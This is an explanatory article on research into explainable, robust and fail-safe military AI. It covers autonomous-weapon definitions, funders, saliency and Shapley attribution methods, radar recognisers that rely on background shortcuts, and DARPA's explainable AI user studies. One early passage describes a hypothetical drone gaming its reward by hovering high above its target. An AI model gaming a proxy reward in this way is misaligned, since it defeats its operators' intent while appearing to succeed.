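# Academic Research on Explainable, Robust and Fail-Safe Military AI

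## What do explainable, robust and fail-safe mean for military systems, and who does the research?

Military artificial intelligence is software that does work a soldier, pilot or analyst would otherwise do by judgement, such as picking out vehicles in drone video, steering an aircraft or proposing targets. Most recent systems depend on machine learning, in which a program learns from examples or practice instead of following rules written by a programmer. Learned programs are far better than hand-written ones at tasks such as recognising images, but they are also much harder to check, which matters in war because a mistake can kill the wrong people.

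Universities and independent laboratories study three properties of military AI. Explainability is the degree to which a person can learn why a system gave a particular output or how it will behave. Robustness is the ability to keep performing when an enemy or unfamiliar conditions change the inputs. Fail-safe design takes a system to a state of acceptable risk when something goes wrong. Official documents often group all three under "trustworthy", which obscures that a system can have one and lack the other two.

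### One drone, three properties

A small drone can carry a camera and a neural network that labels the vehicles below as tanks, trucks or cars. This kind of automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

Explainability means that an operator can find out why a system labelled an object a tank. An explanation that points to the turret is reassuring, but one that points to the churned mud around the vehicle means the network will probably miss a tank on tarmac. Robustness means that the label stays right when the scene changes. Someone may change it deliberately to create an adversarial example, an input altered so that a model gets it wrong, such as a truck with a printed pattern on its roof. The change may also be unintentional, as in distribution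 shift, where the data a model meets in use differs from the data it was trained on. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Fail-safe design assumes that some errors will still occur and determines what the system does next.

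The drone could easily be explainable, robust or fail-safe without being the other two. A recogniser made of a few rules about length, wheelbase and engine heat would be completely explainable, but a tarpaulin and a cold engine would defeat it, and nothing in the rules would stop the drone from acting on the mistake. A large network trained on pictures from many countries and seasons might be robust enough to identify nearly every vehicle correctly, though nobody could tell the operator what it relied on. An unarmed drone that cannot leave a marked area and lands at a chosen spot when it loses its radio link would be fail-safe even with an unreliable and opaque network, because its failures would do little harm.

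These properties affect each other. An enemy who learns that jamming sends a drone home has an easy way to get rid of it, so a fail-safe response needs some robustness of its own. "Acceptable risk" always includes some risk of failure. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists jamming, decoys, coding errors, human error and unexpected battlefield situations among the possible causes of failure. It adds that minimising failure does not mean getting the risk as low as possible by never engaging a target.

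### Why nobody can read a trained model

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels goes in as 921,600 numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The results go to the next layer. One layer computes y = f(Wx + b), where x stands for the inputs, W for the weights, b for the constants, f for the function and y for the results. Training begins with arbitrary weights. The training software compares the network's output for a labelled picture with the right answer, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process over thousands or millions of pictures.

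A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of labels. The drone's network produces one score per label, and the softmax formula turns the scores z into positive shares that add up to one: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Scores of 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 0 for car become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. These look like probabilities, but they are often poor estimates of how likely each label is to be right. If the drone flies over a combine harvester, which is not on the list, the three shares still add up to one, and the top label will still be tank, truck or car.

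Reinforcement learning suits tasks where a program must choose actions instead of labelling inputs. The software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward after each. Training adjusts the network towards actions that bring the largest expected total reward, E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. To teach the drone to follow a truck, an engineer might reward it for keeping the truck in view and penalise it for hitting trees. Because this reward only stands in for what the engineer wants, the drone could learn a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that scores very well by hovering far above the trees, where the truck is in view but only as a speck.

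Ordinary safety engineering starts with a written specification, such as "below 30 metres, climb", and a reviewer can trace the code back to it. Engineers use machine learning for tasks like recognising a truck because nobody can specify in terms of pixels what a truck is. The training pictures take the place of the specification, but they don't define what should happen with inputs unlike any of them. Two networks trained on the same pictures can get the same test score and still behave differently on a third set. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, a British policy review, uses the common term "black box" for models whose workings are "completely opaque", even to their designers. That is slightly too strong, since designers can inspect every weight, although they cannot work out a requirement from the weights.

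### Which of these systems is an autonomous weapon?

If the drone carried a warhead instead of only observing, US policy would classify it by who picks the target. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without "further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Under the directive's glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not.

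If an operator marks three trucks on a road and the drone follows and strikes them, it is semi-autonomous, even though its network tracks them and guides the final approach. If the operator instead sends the same drone into a valley to hit any tank its network finds, it is autonomous. It is still autonomous if an operator watches and can call off the attack; the directive calls such a weapon operator-supervised. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons to the popular phrase human "in the loop", supervised ones to "on the loop" and fully autonomous ones to "out of the loop".

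The American definition does not depend on machine learning. Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy* that the Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns, which defend ships against incoming missiles, date from the 1970s and contain no AI, yet still meet it. Much software that does use machine learning falls outside the definition because the directive excludes unarmed platforms. It does not cover a reconnaissance drone that flies itself or a supply truck that drives itself, however sophisticated the autonomy.

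Decision-support software, which finds, ranks or proposes targets for a person who then decides, is hard to classify. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries an official's statement to Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. It also describes targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. CSIS wants the definition to include targeting software because it expects that the software will soon make the lethal choice and the drone will only carry it out. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would include a system if it needs machine learning to function, with the particular risks that brings, and if that learning contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force with some degree of autonomy. Because advice counts, many decision-support tools would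 meet their definition.

Allies define autonomy differently. NATO's definition refers to "acquired knowledge and an evolving situational awareness". Schraagen regards this as a rather high bar, which a 1970s ship gun meets only if the definition is read generously. Krause quotes a definition from Britain's Ministry of Defence that expects an autonomous system to be capable of "understanding high-level intent and direction". Krause prefers to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of agreement as a critical gap. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive.

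The categories matter to researchers mainly because the consequences of an error differ between them. If a network in a decision-support system mistakes a tractor for a tank, a person may catch the error. On an unarmed drone, the same error makes a report wrong, and in an autonomous weapon there may be nobody to notice it.

### Who does the work, and who pays

University groups do much of the basic research. In the United States, a professor typically wins a grant from the Army Research Office, the Office of Naval Research or the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, assigns doctoral students to the problem and publishes the results. Civil science agencies and technology companies fund a good part of the underlying methods, which armed forces then use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the gap between civilian and military uses of modern AI unusually small. They worry that, as a result,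 classified funding could limit what universities publish, and scientists could find their programmes absorbed into defence work without a clear way to opt out. They present these as risks and scenarios, and do not measure how common they are.

American universities also run large laboratories for the government. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland is a university-affiliated research center, which means it has a long-term relationship with the Defense Department to maintain particular technical skills. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute are federally funded research and development centers. The government pays for most of these centers' work, and in return they accept limits on competing with private companies. Unlike most campus researchers, their staff can hold security clearances and work with classified data and real equipment.

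Non-profit institutes such as SRI International in California also take research contracts. The armed services have their own laboratories, including the Army Research Laboratory and the Naval Research Laboratory, whose scientists regularly publish with academics. Papers often combine civilian and military affiliations. The paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, for example, comes from Harvard and the U.S. Army War College. Outsiders can still read only the unclassified research, which tends to be early work.

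The most influential funder is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), founded in 1958, which has no research laboratories of its own. A programme manager, hired for a few years, defines a problem that looks too risky for the armed services, pays several competing teams of universities and companies to work on it, and often pays a separate group to test the results. A programme usually ends after about four years, whether or not the result has a buyer. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, credit DARPA with leading American military research on reliable behaviour in the field and on resistance to attack. Its programmes on explanation, deception and assured autonomy shape much of the academic research agenda.

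Nothing elsewhere matches it in scale. In Britain, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory does research for the Ministry of Defence and commissions more from universities. Civil money matters there too. The public funder UK Research and Innovation paid for the £33 million Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Programme, which included defence as one application. Krause wrote for the programme's hub, which Southampton, Nottingham and King's College London ran. The Laboratory's Dutch counterpart is TNO, an applied research organisation with a large defence branch, where Schraagen works on human factors. Australia has its Defence Science and Technology Group and has also used defence money for a cooperative research centre on trusted autonomous systems, which brings universities and companies together. NATO's Science and Technology Organization mostly coordinates research by scientists whom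 member states send to its working groups and pay from national budgets.

Konaev and her colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed the fiscal year 2020 research budgets of the US Army, Navy, Air Force and DARPA. The word "trust" appeared in the descriptions of 18 of the 789 research components related to autonomy (2.3 per cent) and 11 of the 287 related to AI (3.8 per cent). These percentages don't measure the share of research devoted to safety because, as Konaev and her colleagues note, other descriptions used words such as robustness, assurance and explainability. They concluded that the services preferred to engineer better properties into the machine and spent less effort on how people come to trust one.

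That account is six years old, and newer figures mostly measure how fast the field has grown. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon had more than 300 AI projects under way. It surveyed officials from ten of them, and six of the officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and a team that has identified risks may be better prepared than one that has not looked for them. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys drones and other autonomous systems, had a budget of $225 million when it was created in late 2025 and a budget request of roughly $54 billion for fiscal year 2027, according to CSIS. Neither figure shows what share goes to making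 the systems explainable, robust or fail-safe.

### From a paper to a fielded system

Engineers use technology readiness levels to describe how far an idea is from working equipment. NASA devised the nine-step scale in the 1970s, and the Defense Department later adopted it. The right-hand column shows how the levels apply to the vehicle recogniser.

| Level | What the developers have shown | The drone's recogniser |
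|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Basic principles, then a possible use | A theory of why networks misread altered images |
| 3 | Proof of concept | A new training method works on a public set of photographs |
| 4 | Parts work together in a laboratory | The network runs on the drone's own computer, on a bench |
| 5 | Parts work in a relevant environment | It labels live video from a mast over a test range |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | The drone flies over the range and labels parked vehicles |
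| 7 | A prototype works in an operational environment | Soldiers use it in a field exercise |
| 8 | The finished system passes its official tests | The production model completes test and evaluation |
| 9 | The system has worked on real missions | Units use it in war |

Most academic papers on the three properties describe work at technology readiness levels 1 to 4, while a flight test of a research aircraft reaches 5 or 6. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover the early part of the scale. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, its official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it does not apply to science and technology work, which Breaking Defense described as laboratory work, pre-prototypes and field experiments. The directive's senior review begins at formal development. A major programme enters that stage at Milestone B, where the department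 has customarily expected level 6.

The scale is less suited to learned systems. It records that something worked in a "relevant environment", which engineers can usually specify for a radio or an engine as certain levels of heat and vibration. For a neural network, the relevant environment includes every kind of vehicle, background, weather and disguise it may encounter, and retraining it on new pictures makes it in some respects a new component. A level 6 rating based on tests of a recogniser over a range in Nevada does not cover its use in a Baltic winter. Schraagen repeats a remark, which the safety researcher David Woods got from the engineer John Doyle, that modern simulation and prototyping tools make it relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything if the conditions are ideal enough.

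## How do explanation methods work, and do they show what the model used?

An explanation method works out which parts of an input led a trained model to a particular output. For the drone's recogniser, the result is usually a heat map over the picture, with the strongest colours on the pixels that counted most towards "tank". A heat map centred on the turret is persuasive but may not show what the network used. Researchers therefore test explanations for faithfulness, the degree to which they reflect what the model computed.

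### What the main methods compute

Gradient saliency uses the same calculus as training, but it keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. If S(x) is the score of the chosen label on picture x, the map is

E(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x

The gradient gives one number per input value, and a single backward pass computes them all. The method is fast, but it only describes the effect of very small changes to the input. If the score for "tank" is already at its maximum, dimming a few pixels makes no difference, so the gradient is close to zero even for the pixels that show the turret.

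Several variants try to fix this or produce cleaner pictures. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of pictures running from a blank one to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the blank and real pictures. Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network. Grad-CAM stops at the last layer that still records where things are, and highlights a coarse region instead of individual pixels.

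Occlusion is a cruder method. The software covers a patch of the picture with a fixed value, runs the network again and records how far the score falls. It then slides the patch along and repeats, and each pixel gets the average fall over all the patches that covered it. The result depends on the value used to cover the patch. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, show an aerial picture that a network scored 0.90 for farmland. Covering part of the farmland with black raised the score to 0.99. Networks give unreliable scores on pictures unlike their training data, and few training pictures contain black rectangles. Klotz and colleagues add that a value of zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image.

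Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs and the winnings are the model's score. For n inputs, the credit of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have their real values and the rest have a baseline value, such as zero. The second bracket is therefore what input i adds when it joins S. The first is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The credits always add up to the difference between the real score and the baseline score, a property that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls completeness. Calculating the credits exactly takes a lot of computation, since even twenty inputs have more than a million subsets.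 For pictures, researchers therefore either group pixels into a few regions or use software such as SHAP, which approximates the values.

A counterfactual explanation is the input x′ closest to the original input x that the network labels differently. It might show the operator, for example, that the network would have labelled the image "truck" if the gun barrel had been missing. When the software searches over raw pixels, the closest such image often looks identical to the original, which makes it an adversarial example and useless as an explanation. Researchers avoid this by restricting the search to realistic images, but that requires a second model to define which images are realistic.

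A model can also be readable from the start. A short decision tree or a list of if-then rules needs no separate explanation, because a person can follow the calculation. Some neural networks are partly readable. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier built so that a person can read its result patch by patch.

### A small example

Suppose a model multiplies two inputs, f = x₁x₂, where x₁ is 1 if a turret is visible and x₂ is 1 if tracks are visible. For a tank in plain view, both inputs are 1, so f = 1. The baseline is zero for both inputs.

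Occlusion sets x₁, the turret input, to zero. This lowers f from 1 to 0, so the turret gets a credit of 1. The tracks also get 1. Shapley values instead average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. Adding the turret first leaves f at 0, and adding it second raises f from 0 to 1, so its average contribution is 0.5. The tracks also get 0.5.

Both results are correct. Occlusion measures how much the score would drop if one feature were removed and the other kept. Shapley values divide the total fairly between the features, so they must add up to 1, whereas the occlusion credits add up to 2. A second model, f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which outputs 1 if at least one feature is visible, shows what each method can miss.

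| Method | Credits when the model needs both features | Credits when either feature is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

In the right-hand column, occlusion and the gradient give no credit to the model's only two features, because each can substitute for the other. Shapley values do credit them, but the values are the same for both models, even though an enemy could defeat the first model by hiding only the tracks and would have to hide both features to defeat the second.

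Counterfactuals are also ambiguous, because the nearest point that changes the label depends on how distance is measured. Suppose both inputs are 1 and the label changes when x₁x₂ drops to 0.5. By straight-line distance, the nearest such point lowers both inputs to about 0.71. If distance is the sum of the changes, the nearest point lowers only one input, to 0.5.

### Does the map depend on the model at all?

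The best-known test of faithfulness comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). It is based on the idea that a map which explains a network should change when the network does. In the first experiment, the researchers replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

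The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the model's layers were randomised, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same even after every layer had been randomised. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines and involves no training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several blocks of layers had been randomised, the outline of a bird was still recognisable, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that judging maps by eye is misleading.

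Passing a sanity check proves only that a map depends on the network's weights, which is a weak requirement. A failure may also prove less than it first seemed, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the pictures. When the task was designed so that each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that locate objects as well as name them, which is closer to what a drone needs.

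A more demanding test is to plant a false clue and check whether the map shows when the network used it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) added a faint watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set it appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In a second it appeared on half of each, and in a third on none. The networks trained on the first set did use the watermark. Their score on a standard measure of classification, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer informative.

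All five methods in the experiment marked the watermark strongly, even for networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in how much importance the maps gave that area, while its usefulness as a clue in training explained at most 3 per cent. An analyst with such a map would have suspected all three networks equally. However, Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, and they used absolute values, which discard the plus and minus signs that had changed under randomisation in the 2018 experiments. Pooling many maps may also help. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summed maps over named parts of many pictures and detected planted shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of cases.

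### Removing what the map marks

Most recent benchmarks measure faithfulness by deletion. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score after the software removes the features that the explanation picked out, and sufficiency is the fall when it keeps only those. The two measures can contradict each other. If the explanation for the two-feature tank is "the turret", and the model needs both features, removing the turret takes the score from 1 to 0, a perfect result for comprehensiveness. Keeping only the turret also takes the score to 0, the worst possible result for sufficiency. If the model needs only one feature, the same explanation gets the worst result for comprehensiveness and a perfect one for sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that these two criteria and a third can rank the same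 pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice of criterion must depend on the explanation's purpose.

Deletion tests share occlusion's problem of what to put in place of the removed pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) showed that the ranking of methods depends heavily on this choice. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a related criticism, that a test favours any method that uses the same filler internally.

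Klotz and colleagues, at the Technical University of Berlin, ran the largest of these comparisons on overhead imagery, with five explanation methods, ten metrics and three sets of satellite pictures. On one deletion metric, occlusion did best, averaging 0.73 against about 0.40 for a random map. They then tested whether each metric stayed steady under trivial changes and reacted to serious ones. A perfect metric would score 1, and the two faithfulness metrics scored 0.56 and 0.60. These scores are low partly because farmland or forest can fill most of a satellite picture, so deleting some of it changes little. Deletion may work better for vehicles because they are compact.

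How well an explanation matches the model depends on the data as well as the method. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP on groups of models that were about equally accurate. The rank correlation between the credit SHAP gave each input and the models' actual behaviour was 0.63 for house prices but 0.29 for wine quality, where the eleven chemical measurements overlap. Military sensor data also tend to overlap. For example, a moving vehicle usually has a hot engine.

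One remedy is to train the model on inputs with parts removed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes to the input and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way.

### What radar recognisers used

Radar is the clearest military case, because researchers can check the explanations against a known flaw in the data. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from echoes that a moving aircraft collects, even at night or through cloud. The standard public test set, MSTAR, dates from the 1990s and shows ten types of military vehicle on grassland. The ground around each type has its own radar texture, which recurs in the test pictures.

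In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) at China's National University of Defense Technology divided each image into vehicle, shadow and background. Three regions have only eight subsets, so the team could calculate exact Shapley values, which measure how much each region contributed to a network's output. In eight networks with test accuracy between 93 and 98 per cent, the background contributed 27 to 50 per cent. In the most accurate network, the background contributed the most and the vehicle only 27 per cent.

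Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, reached a similar result without an explanation method. He blanked out the middle of every MSTAR picture, trained a network on the remaining frame of ground, and got 73.3 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 10. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer set with 40 civilian vehicle types, the network got 63.3 per cent, where guessing would give 2.5. Because the network was trained on blanked pictures, the blanks were not unfamiliar input when it was tested. This shows that a network can learn to use the background, but not that a network trained on whole pictures does so. Another of Shaya's experiments gives strong evidence that it does. On scenes absent from training, a network trained on whole pictures scored 22.8 per cent and one trained on the vehicle alone scored 30.8, so the background was lowering the first network's accuracy.

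Shaya describes a study by Heiligers and Huizing in which Grad-CAM heat maps showed that a network with 97.6 per cent accuracy relied on the background for six of the ten vehicles. This supports the use of explanation methods, although Schumacher and colleagues had reported the flaw in 2004, more than a decade before Grad-CAM existed.

There is less evidence for infrared images. *A Comparison of Deep Saliency Map Generators on Multispectral Data* (2021) found that saliency maps differ between infrared and visible images of the same road scenes, but this difference does not show whether either set of maps is faithful to the model. *Right Answer, Wrong Heat* (2026) found that some language models answered questions about infrared images correctly but justified their answers with shapes or headlight reflections.

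### Looking inside the network

The methods described so far mostly compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the parts of the model in between do. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will match something a person can name.

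Even then, somebody has to work out which features mattered. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 such features with SHAP, then altered the features directly and measured the effect. The correlation between predicted and actual importance was 0.256, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation for whether a feature pushed the output up or down was indistinguishable from zero. The weights of a linear model predicted this direction better, at 0.410.

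Researchers with access to a network's internals have also found a fault in ordinary heat maps. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that a heat map can preserve the network's output while activating different internal units from the original picture. A deletion test that checks only the output would miss this.

### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

DARPA built its explainable AI programme on the assumption that more readable models are less accurate. Gunning's 2016 slides for prospective bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, plotted prediction accuracy against explainability, with neural networks as the most accurate and decision trees as the most explainable. His 2017 programme update, under the same title, renamed the accuracy axis "learning performance". Both versions mark the explainability axis "notional", and the points are not based on measurements.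 In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha wrote more cautiously that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between the two. They wanted the programme to overcome it by making networks more explainable, making readable models more capable, or fitting a readable approximation to a black box.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, published the best-known rebuttal in 2019. She argued that when the data are a table of meaningful quantities, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. She noted that many models can fit the same data about equally well, so if one of them is readable, choosing it sacrifices almost no accuracy. She also argued that an explanation added to a black box must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the model.

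The radar results also raise an objection to the chart's vertical axis. On the standard ATRNet-STAR test, Shaya's network was 87.3 per cent accurate when it could use only the vehicle, against 90.8 per cent without that restriction. In new scenes, the same restriction raised accuracy by 8 points. A vehicle-only network is no easier to interpret, but the comparison shows that preventing a model from using a shortcut can lower its benchmark accuracy and improve its accuracy elsewhere. A chart based on benchmark accuracy would show the drop but not the improvement.

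Rudin's case is strongest for data such as ship tracks, maintenance records or radar signal measurements, where analysts understand what each column means. It is weaker for raw images, where no short list of rules about pixels comes close to a neural network's accuracy. Designers can compromise by training networks to find vehicle parts such as turrets and tracks and using readable rules to combine them, but those networks are still as opaque as before.

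## Do explanations help operators know when to trust a system?

Even a faithful explanation can leave the operator no better at spotting a network's mistakes. Researchers can only find out whether an explanation helps by testing whether people do a task better with it, and they rarely run such tests. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched more than 18,000 papers on explainable AI for claims about people, then read the matching papers by hand to see whether anyone had tested those claims. Fewer than 1 per cent of all the papers reported such a test. The largest exception is DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran experiments with thousands of participants.

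### Trust and well-judged reliance

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is what the operator does with the advice. Reliance is well judged when the operator accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Suppose the drone's recogniser reports 100 tanks and is right about 80 of them. These invented figures show what a persuasive explanation could do:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
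|---|---|---|
| Correct reports accepted, out of 80 | 68 | 76 |
| False reports accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |

The operator now accepts 92 reports instead of 76, and the number of false targets has doubled. A researcher would miss this doubling by measuring only trust, which would make the explanations look successful, or only accuracy, which would show no effect.

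Konaev and colleagues use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and what the technology can do. They describe studies that measured trust with questionnaires, brain recordings and facial expressions, and they cite a review that found too little consistency among the measures. Attitudes to AI also differ for reasons unrelated to any particular machine. They cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70 per cent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States.

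### How DARPA ran its programme

DARPA formulated its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme in 2015 and funded the research from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. DARPA's web page on the programme describes two problem areas, each pairing a type of machine learning with a military job. Data analytics paired classification with intelligence analysis, in which software sifts through video and other media and an analyst has to weed out its false alarms. Autonomy paired reinforcement learning with autonomous vehicles, where an operator reviews what a vehicle did on simulated missions and decides which tasks to give it next.

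Eleven teams built explainable systems. Universities led seven (Berkeley, UCLA, Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon, Rutgers, Texas A&M and Texas at Dallas), and companies and research institutes led the other four (SRI, Raytheon BBN, Charles River Analytics and the Palo Alto Research Center). A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation and developed ways to measure whether an explanation had helped. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

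Gunning and Aha set out four experimental conditions. Participants used a system that explained every decision, the same system without explanations, a version that gave only partial explanations, or a conventional system that could not explain its decisions. The teams were to measure whether people liked the explanations, could predict the system's behaviour, did the task well, and knew when not to trust the system. In the first phase, each team chose its own test problem. Some used StarCraft II, a war game, and others used questions about photographs, so their results cannot be averaged into a single finding about explanations.

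About 12,700 people took part in experiments for DARPA's explainable AI programme, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by DARPA's Turek. Some 10,800 did so unsupervised, for example on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video. The slides don't include a count of soldiers or intelligence analysts. The programme's evidence is therefore mostly about civilians doing unfamiliar tasks with little at stake.

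Turek reports that users preferred systems that gave explanations. He found that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and that they helped more when the AI was wrong. They could also hurt performance, because reading them takes mental effort. He gives no effect sizes, and the slide cites an evaluation report from May 2019, about halfway through the programme. The finding that explanations help more when the AI is wrong matters most for the military, but several experiments outside the programme contradict it.

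### Some agents have nothing to explain

The Charles River team discovered early that a system can perform well without having reasons anyone could report. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent the team trained to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent seemed to dodge skilfully, sometimes turning into a side street at the last moment. The researchers wanted explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would have carried on if the enemy had not been there", but their software never produced sensible ones.

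After a lot of debugging, the researchers began to suspect the agent instead. They removed the enemies, marked patches of the board as already visited and moved the player to other positions, and each time the agent's score fell sharply. It had memorised good moves for the positions it usually met and had no general rule for other positions, so anyone who had only watched it play would have wrongly concluded that it was using tactics.

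Even with a sound agent, Druce and colleagues had too many explanations to choose from, because many different changes to the situation would usually have altered a decision. They borrow a philosopher's example in which some flowers die because the gardener didn't water them, and also because the Queen of England didn't. Both explanations are true, but only the first is useful, and the team knew of no general way to make software pick it.

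Their first experiment with StarCraft II had limited success because the agent needed so many tactics to play well that participants could not learn them in the hour they had with the explanations. The final study tested whether players could judge when to rely on an AI helper. In a small battle, they could hand some of their units to the helper, which was useful in some situations and harmful in others. The participants had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II and held firm but wrong ideas about how game AI behaves. After seeing the explanations, they understood the helper better and their joint scores with it rose. The team found no evidence of a significant improvement without explanations.

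### Oregon State's after-action review

*From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State University, summarises a series of experiments. In the first, 124 people were asked to predict the moves of an agent controlling a tank in a simple game. One group had no explanations, one had saliency maps, one had bars showing the rewards the agent expected, and one had both maps and bars. Only the group with both described the agent's reasoning significantly better than the group with no explanations. Predictions were erratic in all four groups and showed no sign of improving over 14 decisions.

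The researchers then gave 22 students one of two agents for a StarCraft-based game. One planned ahead by searching a tree of possible futures, and its explanation showed part of that tree. The other had no plan to show. Participants with the planning agent made 48 statements about its reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from the other group. But people also put effort into deciding how to do the assessment. To help, the team adapted a procedure the US Army devised in the 1970s for learning from exercises.

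In After-Action Review for AI, a facilitator explains the domain and the agent's objective. For each decision under review, the assessor first predicts what should happen, which prevents them from going along with the agent. The assessor then watches what happens, studies the explanation, writes down why the agent acted as it did and suggests improvements. At the end, the assessor draws general conclusions.

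The main experiment gave two groups of experienced players the same explanations, but only one group followed the procedure. Participants had to find flaws in the agent's reasoning, of which the researchers had identified ten. The group that used the procedure filed an average of 13.2 problem reports per person, against 6.3 for the other group. It also had significantly higher recall (the share of the ten flaws that a participant found) and precision (the share of reports that described a real flaw). Filing more reports would raise recall by luck alone but would normally lower precision, so the rise in both is good evidence that the procedure improved judgement. In the full account of the experiment, *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) suggest that asking participants to label what they saw helped them generalise from single instances.

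The experiment does not show how much the explanations contributed, because no group followed the procedure without them. Participants were also looking for faults in a recorded game, not deciding whether to accept advice during play. The procedure suits an acceptance test or a debriefing much better than a firefight. It also fits a broader view among psychologists who study explanation. The twelve design principles in *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (2023) cover self-explanation, in which people work out an account for themselves, among other topics.

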